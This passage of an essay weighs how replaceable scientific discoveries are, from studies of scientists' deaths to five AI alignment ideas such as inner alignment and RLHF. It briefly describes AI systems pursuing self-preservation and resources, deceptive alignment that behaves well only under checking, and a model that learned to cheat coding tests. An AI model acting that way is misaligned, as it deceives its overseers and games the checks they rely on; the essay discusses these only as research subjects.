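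This is nearly the reverse of what happened in the life sciences, where frequent coauthors did little worse than occasional ones. One possible reason is that many of the life scientists ran their own laboratories and could keep working without a particular partner, while an inventor may depend on the same few people for every project.

The First World War cut scientists off from foreign research even when the people who did it were still working. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), the wartime study described earlier, also compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. After 1914, those who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals and introduced fewer new scientific words. Their productivity fell twice as much if they had relied on the top 1% of research as if they had relied on the top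 3%.

Being cut off from foreign results did harm, which suggests that researchers at home didn't produce substitutes quickly enough. They might have done so eventually, and we don't know which foreign results they were missing.

### Ideas, skills and gatekeeping

People lost different things in these cases, and the same kind of loss did not always have the same effect.

| What people lost | Where it seems to have mattered | Where it made no clear difference |
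|---|---|---|
| A source of ideas | Life scientists on the star's topics; wartime scientists who relied on foreign research | German professors who lost colleagues in their own department |
| A partner's skills or an established way of working | Close-knit teams of inventors | Frequent coauthors in the life sciences |
| Training | Doctoral students in mathematics | Former trainees of life scientists, who already had faculty posts |
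| A gatekeeper or dominant figure | Newcomers, who published more once the star was gone | Coauthors of stars on funding panels |

The studies differ in whom they followed and what they measured, as well as in field, so they don't necessarily show that ideas matter most in the life sciences and partnerships most in industry. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, try to separate ideas from skills within a single field. They studied 9,263 pairs of a coauthor and one of 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008. They measured how far apart the two were in expertise by comparing the journals in which they had published.

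Coauthors with expertise similar to the star's produced significantly less high-quality work after the death, while the others did not. The number of papers fell for coauthors with either very similar or very different expertise, and fell least for those in between. Si and Wang suggest that similar partners give each other ideas, while very different ones supply skills that are hard to find elsewhere. They say their results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly. If they are right, losing a partner's skills can matter in the life sciences too, but it mostly affects how much people publish.

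The results may not carry over to other fields. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over more often where research needs expensive equipment, because insiders would control access to it. Newcomers might find it easier to enter fields where people work alone or in very small groups, such as pure mathematics. Waldinger's research on students and professors doesn't test this, because he didn't measure whether newcomers took up the dismissed professors' topics.

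### Replacing output and replacing results

All of these studies measure what other people produced, but none checks whether anyone reached the results the lost scientist would have reached. Suppose a biologist dies while trying to work out how an enzyme functions, and several newcomers then publish papers on related enzymes. The subfield may soon have more papers than before, even if nobody has answered the original question.

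Even the recovery in volume is less complete than it looks, because the 2019 study excludes the star's own papers, both before and after the death. If the star had published 10 papers a year in a subfield where everyone else published 100, a 5% rise in the others' output would still leave the total down from 110 papers to 105.

The newcomers' references are the best clue to whether they were carrying out the star's plans. The growth came from papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier papers, and we would expect many of them to build on that work if they were following those plans. This suggests that the newcomers mostly produced different results from those the star would have produced, but it is far from proof, because papers that report the same discovery often cite different work, as we saw with twin papers in physics.

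These studies found that other researchers change how much they publish after a star dies, whereas the earlier calculations of the annual rediscovery probability, *h*, assumed that everyone else carries on as before when a researcher gives up a project. If *h* was 2.5% and every paper by someone else had the same chance of containing the missing result, the 5% rise in papers would increase *h* to only about 2.6%. But former collaborators, who published 21% less, may be the only people who know enough to find the result. In that case, *h* would fall to about 2%, and the mean wait would grow from 40 years to about 50.

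A star's presence may also delay other people's results. Some of the highly cited papers that newcomers wrote after the death might have appeared earlier if the star had never worked on the subject. A scientist can therefore be very hard to replace and still contribute less, on balance, than their own results suggest. Azoulay and colleagues think the stars' overall contribution was probably positive, given their earlier achievements, but studying the deaths can't settle this. *Superstar Extinction* acknowledges that a full account would have to include what the field gained while the star was alive, and its authors could think of no experiment that would reveal that gain.

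### What a study by contribution type would need

None of the studies described here sorts the missing work into empirical findings, techniques, theorems and frameworks. Si and Wang's measure of expertise comes closest, but it would treat a theorist and an experimenter as similar if they published in the same journals.

To compare the types, researchers would need a record, written before each scientist died, of what that scientist planned to do next. Grant applications are a good source because they usually list specific aims. People who didn't know which applicants had died could sort the aims by type and decide in advance what would count as achieving each one. They could then search the later literature for matching results, including those described in different terms. They would have to separate work by students who had the dead scientist's notes from work by people who had never heard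 of the plan, because only work by the second group would be independent rediscovery.

The study would also need a matched group of applicants who lived. Many planned results never appear because the idea was wrong or the experiment failed, and no other scientist could have produced them. If living applicants achieved only half of their aims, we should expect that about half of the dead applicants' aims would have failed even if those applicants had lived.

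Finding enough frameworks would be the hardest part. Suppose that *h* is 2.5% for achievable empirical findings and 1% for achievable frameworks. Other people would then produce 22% of the missing findings and 10% of the missing frameworks within ten years. The study would need about 130 missing results of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Findings would be easy to collect, but if only one planned result in 100 is a framework, finding 130 frameworks would require about 13,000 planned results.

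Grant applications would also miss many frameworks, because a scientist who can describe a new framework in a proposal has already done much of the work of creating it. Private papers might contain more of them. When Darwin finished his 1844 essay on natural selection, he left his wife a letter asking her to have it published if he died. If he had died the next year, biology would have lost the evidence he later collected, but probably not the idea.

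## How replaceable conceptual work in AI alignment is

AI alignment researchers study how a trained system could come to pursue something other than what its developers intend, and how to prevent or at least detect this.

The argument that their work is hard to replace has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Researchers duplicate new frameworks and precise problem statements less often than other results.
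2. Much alignment research consists of frameworks and problem statements.
3. Alignment research is therefore harder to replace than most research.

The premise about frameworks is plausible, but nobody has measured how often frameworks are independently duplicated. The chance account predicts the premise, and the long-neglected theories that Niehans found in economics fit it loosely.

Alignment research was more conceptual in 2010 than it is now. Back then a small group of people wrote mostly essays and informal arguments. Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. Many of them test techniques on trained models, and several near-duplicate techniques have appeared since 2023. Nobody seems to have sorted the field's output by contribution type.

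Even if both premises are true, alignment's frameworks might not be typical frameworks. Five well-known ideas have histories clear enough to check.

### Instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, that systems with very different final goals may still pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom named this idea *instrumental convergence* in 2012 and credited Omohundro, so he did not duplicate the idea independently.

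Other people had already come close to Omohundro's idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) has a section called "Emergent Phenomena in Generic Goal Systems", a title that would also suit Omohundro's paper. By 2003, a leading AI textbook included Marvin Minsky's remark that a machine told to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Outside AI, the philosopher John Rawls based part of his 1971 theory of justice on "primary goods", such as income and opportunities, which he supposed people want whatever else they want.

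Instrumental convergence is a multiple if described loosely. Omohundro listed the intermediate goals and argued for each one. Minsky's remark would fail Patinkin's test because it was hardly his central message, but Yudkowsky was working on closely related questions and would probably have produced something similar within a few years. Later researchers, including Alex Turner and colleagues, proved mathematical versions for simplified environments, but Omohundro and Bostrom had already made the question familiar.

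### Inner alignment

Developers train a neural network by searching for settings that score well on some objective. The resulting network may itself carry out a search, possibly with a different objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the term *inner alignment problem* for the problem of closing the gap between these two objectives. The *outer alignment problem* is the problem of closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers want.

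"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the inner alignment problem with an agent trained to reach doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, an agent that learns to reach red things earns the same reward as one that learns to reach doors. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent that learned to reach red things would skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors.

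On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai asked on a mailing list, "Why are we not faithful servants of our genes?" Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people use contraception, and Dai saw this as a warning about AI. In *My 2003 post on the evolutionary argument for AI*, he recalls that hardly anyone noticed the post and that he forgot it himself. He thinks researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, probably reinvented the idea around 2016. The idea seemed new to him when he heard it at a MIRI workshop.

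The reinvention may not have been independent, although it looks like Mendel's case on a small scale. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had also founded the mailing list, and he could easily have read Dai's question and forgotten where he got the idea. In his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, he asked why evolution produced brains that would invent condoms. He later wrote Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, where he warned that strong optimisation pressure can turn a system into an optimiser with its own goals. LessWrong's *Mesa optimization* dates that text to "probably" 2016 and mentions two further posts by Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI.

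Even if nobody at MIRI remembered the post, a 13-year gap is only weak evidence that the idea was hard to find. The decade in which Muth's work was neglected was weak evidence for the same reason.

People outside this circle also had parts of the idea. Evolutionary psychologists had been saying since about 1990 that animals carry out evolved adaptations and don't directly pursue fitness. In November 2016, two teams of machine-learning researchers posted papers eight days apart showing that a trained network can run a learning algorithm of its own. Jan Leike and colleagues described a "reward-result gap" in 2018, and Hubinger and colleagues treat the inner alignment problem as one type of reward-result gap. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a slow "outer" loss that trains a fast but possibly misguided "inner" one, though it's unclear whether he described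 this before the 2019 paper.

Only Hubinger and colleagues seem to have put the pieces together. They defined the terms, asked which training conditions make the problem more likely, and analysed *deceptive alignment*, in which a system pursues the training objective only as a means to some other goal. Without their paper, researchers would probably still have been worried about the problem by 2019, but they might have kept discussing it in several incompatible vocabularies.

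### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses a problem in probability theory. Suppose φ is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be certain of φ before doing any calculation, and nobody can reason like that.

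Garrabrant and colleagues' solution treats beliefs as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents stands for a belief of 50%. They call a reasoner a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a computer can generate reasonably quickly could make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited loss, and they construct one.

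1. For any single trader, it is possible to find prices at which that trader doesn't want to trade.
2. A computer can list all the relevant traders one after another and combine their trades into those of one "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day.
3. Setting prices each day at which the supertrader won't trade gives beliefs that no trader on the list can exploit.

The paper lists 17 properties that people had wanted from such reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to have two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten more followed.

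Many people had worked on the problem. I. J. Good recognised it by 1950. In 1964 Haim Gaifman formalised part of what a solution should look like, and in 1967 Ian Hacking suggested weakening the usual argument that a rational person can't be made to lose every bet. In 2012 Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues used a betting market as a learning algorithm. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed an attractive way of assigning the probabilities, but other researchers proved the same year that no computer could approximate it.

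A contributor to the LessWrong thread on counterfactual discoveries nominated logical induction and judged that nobody else had been close to discovering it. The contributor knew the earlier work, including Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's account of probability as a betting game, and the judgement seems right for the full result. Garrabrant also co-wrote two earlier attempts at one of the 17 properties, so the people closest to the result seem to have been working with him.

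Many people discovered the problem, but as far as anyone knows, only one team has solved it. If nobody else was close, that may be largely because nobody else was trying. Philosophers had little reason to want an algorithm, and most computer scientists had little reason to want probabilities for every statement of arithmetic at once. Since 2016, anyone who wants them has been able to read the paper, so a late duplicate is unlikely too.

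### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 point each.

The outcome of a prisoner's dilemma can change if the players submit programs that read each other's source code before choosing. R. Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) all presented essentially the same program, which cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program.

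Of the five cases, this is the best candidate for a multiple in Merton's sense. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, say that Tennenholtz "reproduced this result", which leaves open whether he knew of the earlier papers. Many later readers evidently did not know of them. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes the game as "first studied by Tennenholtz", but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites all three, none of whom was working on AI alignment.

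The matching program is fragile because adding a comment to one of two identical copies makes both defect. Barasz and colleagues replaced it with FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself.

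1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. By their design, if B is provable then A is true, and if A is provable then B is true.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

FairBots written in different programming languages can still cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, so counting publications would misidentify the discoverer.

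Others tried to fix the same weakness. Wiebe van der Hoek and colleagues looked for stable combinations of strategies that respond to each other, but some games have several such combinations and others have none. Caspar Oesterheld later found a simpler fix. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The occasional cooperation stops the two programs from simulating each other endlessly.

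Oesterheld knew about FairBot, so his program isn't an independent duplicate. But it suggests that a different technique could have served much of FairBot's purpose, as often happens with inventions.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second network learns to give each output a score *r* that fits their choices, usually with the formula

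P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Developers then train the model to produce outputs with high scores. (The formula is itself a multiple. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929 to rank chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it again in 1952.)

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone were training agents on human approval by 2009. In 2011, two teams presented papers on learning from preferences at the same European conference. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in June 2017 that the approach works with deep neural networks. That September, a group that included Stone published a deep-learning version of the method he had developed with Knox. If Christiano's team had not done the work, a similar technique would probably have appeared within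 months.

It is less clear how soon somebody would have applied it to language models. Looking back on this work at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano writes that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He thinks that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT and would have used RLHF, or something equally good, without his influence.

One commenter disputed this. He argued that before ChatGPT, the only company besides OpenAI to set up its own RLHF process was Anthropic, which some of the same people had founded. Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialisation. DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF in 2022, but this isn't a clean counterexample, because Geoffrey Irving had started OpenAI's language-model work on RLHF before he moved to DeepMind and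 led the Sparrow project.

Christiano and his critic also disagreed about whether other methods could have replaced RLHF. Christiano thought that ordinary training on good examples of dialogue would have had much the same effect. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in early 2023 and which he believed was trained without RLHF. Someone else replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. The example is weak evidence because nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

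The critic's best point was that people had defended RLHF research inconsistently. He recalled people defending it as work that might not otherwise happen, while others now excused its commercial effects by saying it would have happened anyway. If the work would otherwise have happened only slightly later, both its benefit and its harm are smaller. Christiano answered that the team did the work before it mattered commercially so that researchers could start on the next problem sooner. This is coherent if companies adopt a technique when they need it, regardless of when someone invents it. But he concedes that the follow-up methods mostly didn't work on models of that size, so the head start was less useful than he had expected.

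### How the five cases compare

| Idea | Reached in outline by | Reached in detail by |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Minsky, Yudkowsky, Omohundro | Omohundro, then Bostrom, who built on his work |
| Inner alignment | Dai, later people at MIRI | Hubinger and colleagues |
| Logical induction | Good, Hacking and others, who worked on the problem | Garrabrant and colleagues |
| Cooperation between programs | McAfee, Howard, Tennenholtz | Slepnev, then Barasz and colleagues |
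| RLHF | At least three groups by 2011 | Christiano and colleagues, with a similar method months later |

All five ideas have several discoverers when described loosely, but only RLHF, the one that is most clearly a technique, has close duplicates when described in detail. This gives some support to the premise about frameworks, although marginal utility also lost most of its discoverers when described in more detail.

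We should judge an idea's replaceability at the level of detail other people rely on. Most arguments that mention instrumental convergence need only the loose version, so Omohundro was probably quite replaceable. Later work on logical induction relies on the criterion itself, which no earlier writer could have supplied.

Some conceptual work in the table, such as logical induction and FairBot, combines a framework with a theorem. The proof of the FairBot theorem is short enough that another logician could have found it in an afternoon once someone had asked the question.

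### Whether laboratories would have met the problems anyway

AI companies need their products to do what customers ask, so some people expect them to solve many alignment problems without help from specialists. RLHF and a March 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI both support this view. The paper describes a model that learned during training to pass coding tests by cheating, which an engineer could notice without a theory of inner alignment.

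The view that conceptual work is replaceable is weaker for problems that don't show up in testing. A deceptively aligned system would behave well while developers were checking, so ordinary product failures might never draw attention to the problem. Companies also have no obvious commercial reason to work on logical induction.

We can't observe what laboratories would have done without the earlier ideas, because many of their researchers already knew those ideas. Christiano and Irving helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, and Hubinger later joined Anthropic. When a company recognises misbehaviour as an alignment problem, it may be using a framework that somebody else developed.

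### Whether the field still lacks a paradigm

Alignment researchers have often called their field pre-paradigmatic, and parts of it still fit Kuhn's description. Garrabrant and colleagues say a major obstacle in their subject is that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution", so they began by listing 17 properties. They note that no method can have all of them, so even people who accept the whole list must choose which to give up.

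Researchers similarly disagree about RLHF, a much more practical subject. Christiano regards it as a basic step that makes harder problems easier to study. His opponents think it may hide those problems, or that the whole approach can't work. In Whitley's terms, strategic uncertainty is high because the researchers disagree about which problems matter.

Technical uncertainty has fallen considerably in some areas. Researchers who study the internals of language models use the same open models and many of the same tools. Lee Sharkey argued in June 2025 that this area isn't pre-paradigmatic, because it inherited its basic assumptions from neuroscience and earlier research on neural networks, and now has to deal with the anomalies those assumptions produce.

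Alignment therefore looks more like a group of schools, as the study of electricity was when the Leyden jar was invented, than like a field with no agreed questions. We expect the least duplication in work that belongs to no school, such as an attempt to say what questions researchers should ask. The five cases also provide the least evidence about this kind of work, since each is an idea that some school took up.

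### Singular discoveries as models

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, started a 2024 LessWrong thread to find discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He advises anyone who wants to make a large counterfactual difference to learn from these discoveries rather than from famous ones that several people made independently. One of his examples is Claude Shannon's theory of information. The nearest earlier work that Wentworth knew of came 20 years before it and lacked the central ideas.

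The advice makes sense if singular discoverers did something that others can copy. To find out, we would need to compare them with people who worked the same way and discovered nothing. Someone who spends ten years alone on an unfashionable question resembles Shannon, but also many forgotten researchers.

Another contributor, who thought singletons are hard to verify, described three kinds of evidence that might be convincing. One is testimony from everyone in a small research community that they weren't close to the same result. For logical induction, we have one informed contributor's opinion, and for RLHF, the leading researcher says the opposite.

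A forgotten discovery that people valued as soon as it resurfaced would also count. Dai's 2003 post comes closest, but others already had the idea by the time he drew attention to it. Like Mendel's work, the post may have changed very little despite being far ahead of its time.

The third kind of evidence is a neglected subject that starts to advance as soon as someone pays for it. This may fit logical induction best, because MIRI employed several people to work on a question that few other institutions would have funded. If so, MIRI's decision to hire them may have been the hardest contribution to replace.

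### What five cases can't show

These five ideas are a poor sample because they are famous. They would not include an idea that several people had but nobody used, and Dai's post is part of this history only because he remembered it. A fairer test, which nobody seems to have run, would draw posts at random from the dated archives of the field's forums and search for the same ideas elsewhere.

The lack of detailed duplicates could also reflect how few people were interested. Suppose 30 people were thinking about alignment when one of these ideas appeared, and together they had a 1% chance each year of finding it. The average wait for a replacement would have been 100 years. With 600 people, each as likely to find it as one of the original 30, the annual rediscovery probability, *h*, rises to about 18% and the average wait falls to five or six years.

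That calculation overstates *h* for the present field, because most of the newcomers don't do conceptual work. If only 60 of the 600 do, *h* is about 2% and the wait is 50 years. Either way, the fact that an idea was hard to replace in 2008 is weak evidence that a similar one would be hard to replace now. Language models could raise *h* further, although the models that Zhong and colleagues tested were poor at predicting what human researchers would do.

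### Hard to duplicate and worth having

Logical induction has no known duplicate, but this isn't evidence that it will turn out to matter. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it is far too slow to run. It may still matter if the theory helps someone design a practical method. RLHF became part of how companies train most chatbots, even though many others came close to discovering it.

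Christiano's "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days, which suggests that one person's effect can be small even on something as widely used as RLHF. His critic thought ChatGPT's effect on investment was much larger, and counted it as a harm. If the critic is right on both points, it would have been better for RLHF to come later, and the harder its developers were to replace, the more harm they did.

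Many people in the field think that an alignment idea is useful mainly if it arrives before the systems it concerns. If those systems are 20 years away, an idea with a 10% annual chance of discovery has a 12% chance of still being undiscovered when they arrive. If they are five years away, the chance is 59%. On short timelines, even fairly replaceable work may therefore be worth doing early, and difficulty of duplication matters less when choosing between problems.
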